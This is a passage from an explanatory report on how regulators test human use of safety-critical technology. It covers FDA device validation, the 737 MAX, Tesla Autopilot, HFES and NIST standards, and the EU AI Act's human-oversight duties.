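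When a test reveals a problem, the FDA prefers a design that removes the hazard, then a safeguard such as an alert, and only then a warning or training. In one of its examples, a user connects fresh and used dialysis fluid to the wrong ports because the containers look alike and have identical connectors. A clearer label would help, but different connectors would prevent the mistake. The FDA ranks labels and training last because users have to remember them, the label may not be nearby, and users forget training over time.

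### The final test and the decision

The validation test comes at the end of development. Its participants must represent the real users, carry out every critical task, use the final design and work in realistic conditions. The FDA recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, such as professionals and laypeople, or adults and children. The company's own employees normally cannot take part. Observers may not ask participants to think aloud, because people don't do that in ordinary use. They must also watch what participants do, not just ask them about it, because people often fail to notice their own mistakes.

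Participants' training has to match what real users would get, and the test has to come long enough afterwards for them to forget some of it. The 17 patients in the ID-Cap test had 40 minutes of training and then left for at least an hour. They came back and worked through 12 scenarios, in which they pretended to swallow the capsules. Printed instructions were within reach, but nobody told the patients to read them.

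The patients succeeded in about 97% of their attempts. Several took the capsule before putting on the reader, which did no harm because the reader had about 30 minutes to pick up the signal. One took the reader off too early. Four wrongly said they would put it on its charging pad when it showed a red light. One said that if they could not remember taking a once-daily capsule, they would take another. In the next scenario, where the capsule came with medicine, the same person said they would contact their doctor rather than take a second one.

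The team decided none of this required a change to the device. The FDA reviewed the results together with those for clinicians and administrators, and cleared the ID-Cap in December 2019. The test left out some people who might benefit from such a device. Baumgartner and colleagues name depression and psychosis among the reasons people miss their medicine, but they excluded anyone whose condition affected their ability to make health decisions or follow a doctor's instructions. They say manufacturers should reassess the risks before using the device with particular groups of patients.

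A company can submit results that include serious errors if it shows that it could not practicably reduce them further and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The FDA does not accept a promise to fix a known design flaw in the next version. It accepts a rewritten manual or extra training as a fix for errors on critical tasks only if the company has new data showing that the change works.

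Since August 2026, the FDA has sorted medical device submissions into three categories, which its staff explained in a public briefing, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). A company that changes nothing about the interface, users, uses, settings, training or labelling has to send only a short summary. If the product has no critical tasks, or the company has good reason to think a new test is unnecessary, it sends its reasoning, as with a new blood lancet that works much like existing ones. Otherwise it submits a full report with a validation test, as when a maker replaces the plain screen on an infusion pump's programmer with a colour touchscreen. Whatever it sends, the company still has to manage the risks and keep its own records.

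### Medical devices that use AI

The same procedure already covers AI with a narrow medical purpose. Caption Guidance is software that shows a nurse or doctor how to move an ultrasound probe over a patient's chest to get usable pictures of the heart. According to the FDA's summary of its 2020 decision to allow the product, reproduced in Innolitics' *Caption Guidance*, the developer tested five groups of users, from hospital physicians to medical assistants, and all of them passed the critical tasks.

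"Passing" meant that the software automatically captured at least one of ten standard views of the heart. The pass rate was 100%, but users captured 76% of the views on average, so a stricter definition would have lowered it. The pass rate was therefore weak evidence of what nurses could do with the product. Stronger evidence came from a separate clinical study in which eight nurses with no ultrasound experience each scanned 30 patients. Cardiologists found at least 92.5% of the scans good enough for each of the four main assessments, but only 57.5% good enough to judge the size of a large vein near the heart.

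AI products also change more often than most devices. The FDA accepted a plan in which Caption Guidance's maker described future improvements to the algorithm and how it would test them, mostly without patients. For a later version, according to Innolitics, the company ran another usability test with 16 people who had never scanned anyone and nine who had. On critical tasks, it found no use errors that were likely to injure a patient.

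The FDA's new categories may require too little evidence in such cases. One of the FDA's examples is software that marks growths in the digestive tract. If the company improves the algorithm but leaves the interface unchanged, it needs to send only a summary. But doctors respond to what the software marks as well as to how the screen looks. If a new version misses fewer growths, doctors may search less carefully themselves, and if it raises more false alarms, they may start to ignore it. Comparing the algorithms alone would not detect either effect. A third part of IEC's *Medical devices*, intended as guidance on usability engineering for devices with AI, reached the committee draft stage in September 2026.

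### What 15 users can show

If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A single participant avoids the problem with probability 1 − p, so all n avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The *Enhancing the Usability of Patient Monitoring Devices in Intensive Care Units* study cites IEC guidance that applies this to a problem affecting a quarter of users. Five participants would reveal it about 76% of the time and 15 would reveal it 99% of the time. The chances are much worse for rarer problems:

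| Share of users affected | Seen with 5 participants | Seen with 15 | Seen with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 76% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 99% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 10% |

By the same formula, if none of the 15 participants makes a particular error, the test excludes, with 95% confidence, only error rates above about 18%. If the true rate were 18%, all 15 would avoid the error only about 5% of the time (0.82 multiplied by itself 15 times). To exclude rates above 1%, a company would need 299 participants without a single error, and to exclude rates above 0.1% it would need almost 3,000. An error that 1% of users make would affect 10,000 people if a million used the product.

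A small number of errors also leaves the true error rate uncertain. One of the 17 ID-Cap patients said they would take an extra capsule. The true share of patients who would say so could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to 29%. Smayda and colleagues report one error in 120 opportunities in their simulated-use test, a rate of 0.8%, but the 120 come from 15 people doing eight tasks each. Counted by person, the rate is one in 15, with a plausible range of roughly 0.2% to 32%. The participant who made the error tried to start the walking task with the charging cables still attached to the shoe sensors, and the moderator stepped in. A software bug had hidden the picture in the video that shows how to attach the sensors.

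The FDA knows that 15 participants is a compromise. It bases the number partly on a 2003 experiment in which 60 people used the same piece of software. Repeated samples of 15 drawn from the 60 found on average 97% of the known problems, and never less than 90%. But the known problems were only those that came up among the 60, so the experiment could not show how many rarer ones they all missed. The FDA also points out that the formula assumes a problem is equally likely to affect every user, which is not true of real problems.

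For the FDA, testing a device with people mainly serves to find flaws in the interface and learn what causes them. The agency sets no maximum error rate. When a participant makes a mistake, the company asks what happened, works out which part of the design misled them and decides whether it can fix it. Fifteen participants are usually enough to reveal a confusing button, because such a button tends to confuse many people, but they are far too few to show that a dangerous error is rare. A company that presents a test without errors as proof of that is misusing the test.

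### Flight decks and the 737 MAX

An airliner type makes millions of flights, so rare errors decide whether its design is safe. In the years after the Strasbourg crash, European and American authorities wrote a general rule for equipment that pilots use, numbered 25.1302 in both systems. A company applying for approval must show that qualified, properly trained crews can safely carry out all the tasks involved in the equipment's intended function. Information must be clear and unambiguous, the equipment must behave predictably, and pilots must be able to intervene. As far as practicable, the design must also help pilots manage errors that the company can reasonably expect in service, excluding malicious and reckless acts. A display on which "-33" and "-3.3" mean quite different descents would be hard to defend under this rule.

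Aviation has no standard number of test participants comparable to the FDA's 15 users. Companies use a combination of comparisons to approved designs, engineering analysis, evaluations in mock-ups and simulators, and flight tests. Authorities expect more evidence when equipment is new, complex or closely connected to other systems.

Europe adopted the rule in 2007 and the US in 2013. An aircraft normally falls under the rules in force on the date of application, and Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX in 2012. But that approval also depended on assumptions about how pilots would behave.

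The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could move the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so if that sensor failed, it could repeatedly push the nose down even when the angle was normal. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the unwanted movement, pull back on the control column, use its switches to correct the tail's position and, if necessary, cut off power to the tail's motor.

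Boeing tested part of this assumption in simulators, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the tests reproduced only the movement of the tail, not the sensor failure that could cause it. A failed sensor also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and triggers alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots in the simulator faced none of these warnings. In the FDA's terms, the conditions were not realistic enough to represent actual use.

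In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and he judged the result catastrophic. A US House committee that investigated the approval found no evidence that Boeing had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about this. Later in development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and some of the FAA engineers responsible for the approval did not know about the change.

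Three crews experienced the failure in service. The first, on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, cut off the motor and landed safely. The next day, another crew flew the same aircraft and countered MCAS more than 20 times before crashing into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew cut off the motor but could not move the tail by hand at that speed. They restored power to the motor, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

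Between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that leaving the software unchanged would lead to about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet, even if 99 crews in 100 coped with the failure. At that rate, a simulator test with 15 crews would have had only a 14% chance of including one that failed to cope, even with every alarm sounding. The assumed rate may have been too optimistic, since two of the three crews who faced the failure in flight did not recover.

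The MAX began returning to service in the US in November 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors, can act only once each time the aircraft reaches a steep angle, and cannot move the tail farther than pilots can counter with the control column. Before approving the changes, authorities from the US, Canada, Brazil and the EU had airline crews with different levels of experience try them in a simulator.

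Congress changed the law a month later with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Boeing employees had done much of the approval work on the FAA's behalf, which American law allows. The FAA must now review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour behind findings on critical design features before it can delegate those findings. Such assumptions therefore need evidence, much like claims about the strength of a wing. Companies must also disclose more about systems that can move the controls without the pilot's command.

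The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, now plans to extend this kind of scrutiny to AI. It has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, based on the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA published them for comment on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team, and include guidance on human factors. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to write the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. The specifications are not yet law, but they would put AI in the cockpit under an authority that already has experience examining how users will behave, which most AI products lack.

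### Cars and drivers who stop watching

Drivers get far less training than pilots, and nobody checks how they use a new feature. Regulators have therefore begun to require cars to monitor their drivers. In the EU, every new car has had to warn drowsy drivers since July 2024 and distracted ones since July 2026. At 50 km/h or more, the distraction warning must come once the driver has looked away from the road for about three and a half seconds. Manufacturers must test the drowsiness warning with people and compare the system's warnings with how sleepy the participants say they are.

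A separate United Nations regulation, in force since 2024 and used in Europe, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The systems must check that the driver is still engaged and step up their warnings if not. Manufacturers must also report on how the systems perform after sale.

The US has no comparable federal standard for monitoring drivers. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve a model before it goes on sale. But it can investigate a defect and press for a recall, and in Tesla's case it treated predictable misuse as part of the defect.

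Tesla's Autopilot combines speed control with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla told drivers to stay attentive and keep their hands on the wheel. It meant Autosteer mainly for motorways and similar roads, but drivers could turn it on elsewhere. Misuse was foreseeable, because the NTSB had recommended in 2017 that Tesla and other manufacturers restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for and find better ways to tell whether drivers were paying attention.

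NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. It examined 956 crashes and found patterns in 467 of them. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. In 59 crashes, the agency could establish that the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Foreseeable misuse seemed to play a part in at least 13 fatal crashes.

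The crashes showed that many drivers had stopped watching the road and that the car's checks had not brought their attention back. The figures do not show how often drivers misuse Autopilot, or whether they crash more with it than without it, because the investigators started from crashes and had no comparable record of uneventful journeys. But a regulator looking for a flaw does not need those rates, just as the FDA does not need them when several people in a test press the wrong button.

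In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the US with Autosteer. Tesla accepted in its recall notice that Autosteer's controls might not be sufficient to prevent misuse, but said it disagreed with the agency's analysis. Its software update made alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers turned on Autosteer away from motorways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings.

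Four months later, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the update worked. It had learned of at least 20 crashes involving cars with the new software, and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's decision that Tesla had misled consumers by using the name "Autopilot" in its marketing.

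A medical device maker that added louder warnings to address use errors would have had to show the FDA that the warnings reduced the risk before relying on them. Tesla could send its remedy to two million cars before the regulator looked for evidence that it worked. This process was fast and drew on far more experience than any test with 15 people could provide, but the early evidence came from crashes.

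### What the three regimes depend on

All of these procedures start from a stated use. Testers could list the ID-Cap's critical tasks because its purpose was to record whether someone had taken a capsule. The flight-deck rule refers to the equipment's intended function, and NHTSA could call it misuse to run Autosteer on ordinary roads because Tesla had said where drivers should use it. A general-purpose chatbot has no such stated use, which is one reason its makers cannot simply copy the FDA's procedure.

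Regulators also need to know who the users are. Airline pilots are the easiest to identify, since they hold licences and train on a particular type of aircraft. Patients vary more, but a company can recruit them for tests by illness, age or eyesight. Drivers vary most, and car regulators have relied more on equipment that monitors whoever is driving than on choosing a representative sample.

A test result applies to the version that people tested. Boeing's change to MCAS shows how a modification late in development can make earlier test evidence outdated, and Tesla's update shows how quickly a company can now change a product already on the road. The FDA either asks how each change affects users and their tasks, or agrees in advance which changes a company may make and how the company will check them.

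Finally, a regulator must be able to refuse approval. The FDA, the FAA, EASA and the European authorities that approve new car models can keep a product off the market until they are satisfied with the evidence. NHTSA can act only once cars are on sale. The power to refuse approval is of little use if the regulator does not examine the company's assumptions about how people will behave. The FAA could have withheld approval from the 737 MAX, but it accepted Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond.

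## Turning findings about people into requirements that can be checked

Before a regulator can examine a company's assumptions about people, it has to write down what the company must show. Research findings rarely come in that form. An inspector can't check a product against the finding that people who monitor a reliable system stop paying attention, even if it is true. A rule based on that finding can specify what the company does, what the product contains or what its users achieve.

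### Process, design and performance

A process requirement specifies what a company must do, such as test its product with representative users. The assessor reads the records to see how the company recruited participants, what went wrong and what it changed. Inspection is fairly cheap, and the same requirement can cover very different products. But a company can run the test, record the mistakes, judge each one acceptable and change nothing. Some process requirements produce even less to inspect. Under the State of Oregon's *Human in the Loop Documentation*, a reviewer should be able to say before release: "I am responsible for this. If this is wrong, it's on me". A reviewer could say this sincerely without having looked for errors, although higher-risk uses need more than this statement.

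A design requirement specifies a feature, such as a stop control. An assessor can quickly check for the control by finding and pressing it, and two assessors will usually agree on the result. The feature also costs the company little if it is planned from the start. But a stop control does not help a person who hasn't noticed that anything is wrong, just as the mode label on the Strasbourg aircraft did not help a crew who were looking elsewhere. A legal article in JOLT Digest objects on similar grounds to laws that require a "human in the loop", because they rest on the assumption that whoever is present is able to intervene. Design requirements also go out of date. A rule about the size of an on-screen button is of little use to someone whose AI agent works overnight on a remote server.

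A performance requirement specifies a result, for example that overseers must detect 90% of errors within two minutes. The assessor inspects the test results and checks whether the conditions resembled real use. The company can choose any design that works, but performance requirements are usually the most expensive type because it has to pay for participants, planted errors and realistic surroundings. They are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone, though a company can still make the test easier by planting obvious errors or coaching the participants. Boeing's simulator tests, which left out the alarms that a failed sensor would set off, could have met a loosely worded performance requirement.

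Rules often combine these types. The FDA's validation test is mainly a process requirement, since the agency sets no maximum error rate. A rule can also include a number without setting a performance requirement for people. For example, the EU specifies how soon a car must warn a distracted driver, which is a requirement on the car alone. A rule covering the car and driver together would specify how many drivers must look up in time.

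### The HFES guardrails

In October 2023, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional association with over 3,000 members, proposed its own rules in *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*. The first four of its eleven recommendations apply to AI in general, and the other seven apply to safety-critical uses such as driving, flying, healthcare and power systems.

| | Recommendation, shortened | Type | Could an assessor check it as written? |
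|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Label AI output and identify its sources | Design | The label, yes; sources are harder for a language model |
| 2 | Label false text, images and video as "fiction" or "fake" | Design | Only after establishing what is false |
| 3 | Expose and eliminate bias; tell users the system's known limits | Performance, design | Not without a measure of bias |
| 4 | Make developers liable for their systems | Liability | A matter for legislators and courts |
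| 5 | Explain each output in a form users understand | Design | The explanation, yes; understanding needs a test |
| 6 | Show users, during use, how reliable the system is | Design | The display, yes; its accuracy needs data |
| 7 | Test with representative users, who must be able to detect failures and take over in time | Process, performance | The testing, yes; the result has no pass mark |
| 8 | Give salient and timely alerts | Design | Not without numbers for both words |
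| 9 | Return to a safe state when the system fails | Design | Mostly, by causing faults, once someone defines "safe" |
| 10 | Train users effectively, and again after every software update | Process | The retraining, yes; "effectively" needs a test |
| 11 | Certify autonomous systems as at least as safe as experienced, unimpaired people | Performance | Yes, once someone has measured the people |

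Retraining after every update is among the easiest of these to check, but as written it may be one of the least sensible. If a supplier updates its software weekly, users would need 52 training sessions a year and would probably soon stop listening. HFES's explanation is narrower than its recommendation, and mentions follow-on training for updates that affect the AI's behaviour and control. That is more reasonable, but someone then has to decide which updates qualify, which is hard to know for a machine-learning model without testing.

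The sixth recommendation covers the system's current mode, the reliability of its data or sensors, its confidence, and its ability to handle current and upcoming situations. A display showing "90% confident" next to every answer would satisfy the wording on confidence. An assessor could also check whether about 90% of the answers marked 90% are correct. Even an accurate display might not change what users do, which would need a separate test with people.

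Safe fallback is easier to test, because engineers can disconnect a sensor and watch what happens. But this only tests whether the system responds to failures it can detect. A system that makes an error with high confidence will not trigger its own fallback, and users, the subject of the seventh recommendation, may then be the only protection left.

### Writing a clause on overriding the system

A company could meet a requirement that "people must be able to override the system" just by installing a switch. HFES wants companies to demonstrate that operators can detect a failure and safely take over in the time available, even when they are inattentive or distracted by other tasks.

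Suppose an AI system sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks and one operator supervises it at night. Treated water takes ten minutes to reach the supply main, and the valve that can hold it back takes two minutes to close. The operator therefore has eight minutes from the moment the dose goes wrong. All these figures are invented, but a real clause could have the same parts:

| Part | Wording | Where it comes from |
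|---|---|---|
| Users | Qualified operators from several waterworks, with only the training customers receive | Research on who does the job |
| Task | Supervise the system for four hours at night in a realistic control room, with the usual other duties; one unannounced event occurs after the first hour | Research on attention |
| Failure scenarios | A: a sensor fails and an alarm sounds. B: the system doses wrongly with no alarm. C: the system ignores the first stop command. D: an unusual reading is correct and nothing is wrong | Incident records and engineering analysis; judgement about what to leave out |
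| Measure | In A to C, the share of operators who take manual control and start closing the valve in time; in D, the share who leave the system running | Research on detection |
| Time limit | Eight minutes from the start of the fault | Engineering measurement |
| Threshold | At least 90% in each scenario, shown with 95% confidence | Value judgement |
| Sample | 61 operators per scenario, of whom no more than two may fail | Statistics, once someone has set the threshold |

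Scenario D is included because an operator who shut the plant down at every odd reading would pass the other three. The quiet first hour gives operators' attention time to fade. The assessor, not the company, should set the size of the dosing error in scenario B, since almost anyone would notice a dose a hundred times too high.

The four scenarios need 244 sessions, or 976 hours of operators' time. The company could use the same 61 people for all four, but by the second session they would be expecting something to go wrong. It could also use 29 operators per scenario and allow no failures, which gives the same confidence that at least 90% of operators can override a passing system. But the smaller test is more likely to fail a good system. One that 95% of operators can override would pass a given scenario 41% of the time with 61 operators, and only 23% of the time with 29. The rule-writer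 has to decide how often it is acceptable to fail a good system.

The 90% threshold is also a choice, because research can estimate how many faults operators will miss but not how many a country should tolerate. It may be less strict than it sounds. If 500 waterworks used the system and each had one such fault a year, operators who caught 90% would miss 50 a year. If the country would tolerate only one missed fault a year, operators would have to catch 99.8%, and demonstrating that would take about 1,500 sessions per scenario without a failure. A design requirement would then be better, such as an independent chlorine monitor that closes the valve by itself, because engineers could test it thousands of times without recruiting anyone.

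HFES says a safety-critical AI system should be at least as safe as manual operation, both when the AI is reliable and when it isn't. Under this benchmark, researchers could measure how often operators who set the dose by hand let bad water through, and that figure could replace the 90%. Choosing manual operation as the benchmark is still a value judgement, because a regulator might reasonably expect a new technology to be safer than the old one.

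### Human readiness levels

The waterworks test takes place when the product is nearly finished and a bad result is expensive to fix. HFES's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021), a draft of the standard ANSI/HFES 400, cites estimates from the 1990s that changes cost up to 60 to 100 times more once a design is final. The standard therefore provides a scale for tracking, throughout development, how ready a technology is for its users.

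The scale has nine levels, matching the technology readiness levels that government agencies and industry use to rate technical maturity. At levels 1 to 3, developers study the relevant human abilities and limits and turn them into requirements. The waterworks company would establish here that an operator must react within eight minutes. At levels 4 to 6, people try out increasingly realistic prototypes. At levels 7 and 8, representative users test the final system, so the override clause belongs here. Level 9 is real use, with continued monitoring of how people and the system perform together.

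The two ratings should rise together. HFES treats a human rating one level below the technical rating as a medium risk to the programme until the technology reaches level 7, and a high risk after that. It rates a gap of three levels or more as a very high risk at any stage. Johns Hopkins APL (2022), a research laboratory, describes an Army system that had this problem. Its developers had not fully analysed users' tasks, had set no requirements for carrying it, and had not considered what users could manage mentally and physically.

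*Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) adapts the scale to AI by giving each level one technical and one social condition. Its example is a machine-learning model that ranks maintenance jobs. To complete level 4, the developers must both train and tune the model and have maintenance staff try parts of the task with an early prototype. The paper also reports that the US Department of Defense was adopting the standard.

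Most of ANSI/HFES 400 is a process requirement. Qualified experts decide whether a developer has done enough for each level, without pass marks such as the 90% in the override clause. Handley (2025), in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)*, notes that the standard also gives no process for producing the data and relies on the organisation's existing policies. The result is a single number, according to *Human Readiness Levels and Human Views as Tools for User-Centered Design* (2024). A manager can read it quickly, but a company could get a high number by using lenient experts and easy tests.

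HFES (2023) proposed closing a loophole by requiring developers to test with representative users from level 5 onwards. For early tests, developers could use whoever is available, including students and members of the design team. A catalogue of standards still lists the 2021 edition as the most current. Experience with the scale is limited in some industries. *Use of ANSI/HFES Human Readiness Level to ensure safety in automation* applied it to an oil and gas case and an automated ferry, and found no earlier cases in either industry.

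A further difficulty is that an AI system may keep changing after it reaches level 9. *Human factors in the age of AI* (Vatn and Myklebust, 2026) notes that user testing of rule-based software could end once the product was ready, whereas machine-learning systems that developers retrain on new data have no such clear endpoint. A readiness rating for AI should therefore state which version it applies to.

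### What NIST and ISO/IEC provide

The best-known American document on managing AI risk, the National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), is also mainly about process. Its item on human oversight, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MAP-3.5*, calls for organisations to define, assess and document their oversight processes. A neighbouring item, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MAP-3.4*, does the same for processes that ensure operators are proficient. Other items cover ways to override or deactivate a system. A company could follow the oversight item thoroughly and still employ overseers who miss most errors.

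NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. The actions listed in myctrl.tools' *MAP-3* include keeping tests of human proficiency separate from tests of what the AI can do, and monitoring the results people and AI achieve together. The chatbot trial by Bean and colleagues shows why this matters. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* also lists a NIST suggestion to interview end users regularly about their expectations.

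NIST's framework recommends no safety thresholds. Elham Tabassi of NIST explained at a workshop that this is because methods of assessing and reducing risk vary so much (National Academies, *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management*, 2025). Asked about usability testing and other approaches, she said she would like future editions to cover more kinds of testing. At the same workshop, Erie Meyer of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau argued for clear, explicit rules because new companies can follow them more easily and established companies find them harder to evade.

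The 2023 framework is still current, but NIST is revising it, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In April 2026 NIST released a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile that could eventually apply to places like the waterworks.

Bank supervisors in the US have also chosen judgement over thresholds. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026) suggests more direct human oversight where an AI failure would have worse consequences. A simple program that can make payments may need closer control than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents. This approach lets examiners adapt to each bank, but two examiners could reach different conclusions about the same human overseer.

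The international standards on software quality mostly supply vocabulary. The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010 lists the qualities software should have and replaces "usability" with "interaction capability". ISO/IEC 25059, also from 2023, adds qualities specific to AI, including user controllability, which is how well a user can intervene in time. A rule-writer can use that term to name what the override clause measures, but still has to choose the clause's figures of eight minutes and 90%. The ergonomics standard ISO 9241-210 (2019) describes a process in which designers study users and their tasks, involve them throughout development and evaluate designs with them. Vatn and Myklebust consider the existing standards on human factors and AI too limited, and suggest ANSI/HFES 400 as one approach that companies can already use.

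### How much evidence does a standard need?

Some human factors researchers think their field has been too quiet about AI. They say colleagues hold back firm recommendations because they want the strongest possible methods and evidence, while companies build the systems without that advice. They argue that dismissing a real effect as chance can do more harm than accepting a false one, especially when the technology changes quickly.

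*The AI Danger In the Making*, a 2026 HFES statement, urged Congress to prohibit AI in critical applications such as defence, aviation and healthcare unless certain safeguards and tests are in place. The tests would have to cover, among other things, whether the people monitoring the AI can understand its decisions and detect its errors. HFES based its position partly on decades of research on automation, most of which involved systems very different from today's AI.

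The main argument for caution is that results from one system may not carry over to another. HFES wrote in 2023 that making AI transparent to its users, including about its confidence, significantly reduces poor performance. A year later, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled experiments and found no significant benefit from displaying confidence. HFES may still be right about cockpits and control rooms, since few of those experiments resembled such work and HFES's idea of transparency covers much more than a confidence score. But the pooled results would have given little support to a 2023 law requiring confidence displays for all AI.

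The amount of evidence needed should depend on the type of requirement. A rule that prescribes a design commits every company to building it, so there should be strong evidence that the design works in the relevant setting. A performance requirement needs less evidence beforehand, because each company must produce evidence about its own product. Bainbridge's account of why supervisors miss failures is enough to justify requiring a takeover test at the waterworks. Those drafting the European standard on human oversight must also choose between prescribing a design and requiring a test. An unnecessary test would waste companies' time and money, but if the standard prescribes a display that doesn't help, companies may install it and assume that their overseers can cope.

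## The EU duty of human oversight and its draft standard

The people drafting the European standard on human oversight have little guidance. The AI Act requires that people can oversee high-risk systems "effectively" and divides responsibility for this between the provider and the deployer, but it does not specify how well the overseers must perform.

### What Articles 13, 14 and 26 require

The Act classes AI systems that grade loan applicants as high-risk. If a bank buys one, Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that the bank can understand. The instructions must explain what the system is for, how accurate it is, when it could cause harm and how people should oversee it.

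Article 14 requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that loan officers can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its grades, overrule them and stop the system safely. The officers must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. The provider can build some oversight measures into the product and leave others to the bank, but must identify them all before the product goes on sale.

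Article 26 applies to the bank. It must follow the instructions, monitor the system and choose suitable people to oversee it.

| Duty | Who owes it | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Supply comprehensible instructions (Article 13) | Provider | Whether anyone has to check that deployers understand them |
| Build an interface that allows effective oversight (Article 14) | Provider | How many errors overseers must catch, and how fast |
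| Enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Provider | Whether a written notice is enough |
| Enable overseers to overrule and stop the system (Article 14) | Provider | Whether they must be able to do so in time |
| Appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) | Deployer | How much of each is necessary |

The word "effectively" makes Article 14 resemble a performance requirement, but the article sets no pass mark. The hypothetical overseer who caught 12 of 20 errors might therefore satisfy one inspector but not another. Oversight measures must also match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use, so a provider can argue that a less dangerous system needs less oversight.

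The Act comes closest to setting a numerical requirement for oversight in the case of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If each person would catch 60% of false matches and they judged independently, both would miss only 16% (0.4 × 0.4). But two people who trust the same machine may make the same mistakes. If they always missed the same false matches, 40% would get through, the same share as with one person.

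The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, weakened a related duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures that support staff in learning about it. Article 26 separately requires trained overseers, but only for high-risk systems.

### Why a duty of awareness may not be enough

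Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, as far as the legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier know. They found little in the Act's history to explain why legislators named only automation bias. They argue that the duty, read literally, may do little to reduce the bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier start from a mismatch between the duty and the causes of automation bias. Article 14 requires the provider to enable awareness of the bias, but the overseers work for the deployer. Psychologists have linked automation bias to tiredness, personality, training, workload, task difficulty, accountability, social surroundings and the interface. The provider controls little more than the interface and the instructions. Article 26 covers the deployer but never mentions automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers should still have to enable awareness as far as they control the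 causes, because an overseer's "necessary competence" has to include what is important under Article 14. A deployer could reply that legislators named the bias in Article 14 but left it out of Article 26.

Laux and Ruschemeier's next premise is that awareness of automation bias may not change behaviour. Providers may treat the duty as one of notification and add a paragraph about the bias to the manual, but the evidence on general warnings gives little reason to expect this to help much. A lighter workload could reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Article 14, which demands effective oversight, as requiring measures that work.

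The article's text favours Laux and Ruschemeier's reading, because the list of things overseers must be able to do is introduced as a way to implement the article's earlier paragraphs, including the one that requires effective oversight. The reading is still open to dispute, since the provider literally only has to "enable" awareness, and a good training video might do that even if nobody learned from it.

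The duty could also lead providers to overcorrect for automation bias. A provider could make the system present its grades as less certain, so that loan officers overrule it more often. The bank and its applicants would be worse off when officers reversed good decisions. In signal detection terms, the officers would have a lower threshold for flagging a grade but would be no better at telling correct grades from incorrect ones. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often overruled their AI and still gave very little protection against discrimination.

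The last premise is that awareness is hard to prove because it is a state of mind. One bad decision cannot show that automation bias caused it, since an overseer who catches 60% of errors when fully attentive still misses 40%. Recreating the overseer's work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. A standard psychological test might help one day, but psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious prejudice predicts behaviour.

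The right decision may be unclear. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from other researchers, a provider treats a hiring system as fair if it selects women at 80% or more of the rate for men. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. That fails the provider's test, but an overseer may reasonably think the selection was fair. One more woman would have made the rates equal, and EU discrimination law does not rely on such a fixed ratio. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that courts would have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers had learned about the bias and check time stamps for decisions made suspiciously fast.

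These problems are most serious in a lawsuit about a single decision. An authority that inspects products could ask the provider for the results of a test with planted errors, without having to prove that a particular loan officer was biased on a particular day. Such a test would not resolve disputes about fairness, because testers would first have to agree on which outputs were unfair. But for ordinary errors, automation bias is worth testing for in advance because it is hard to prove afterwards.

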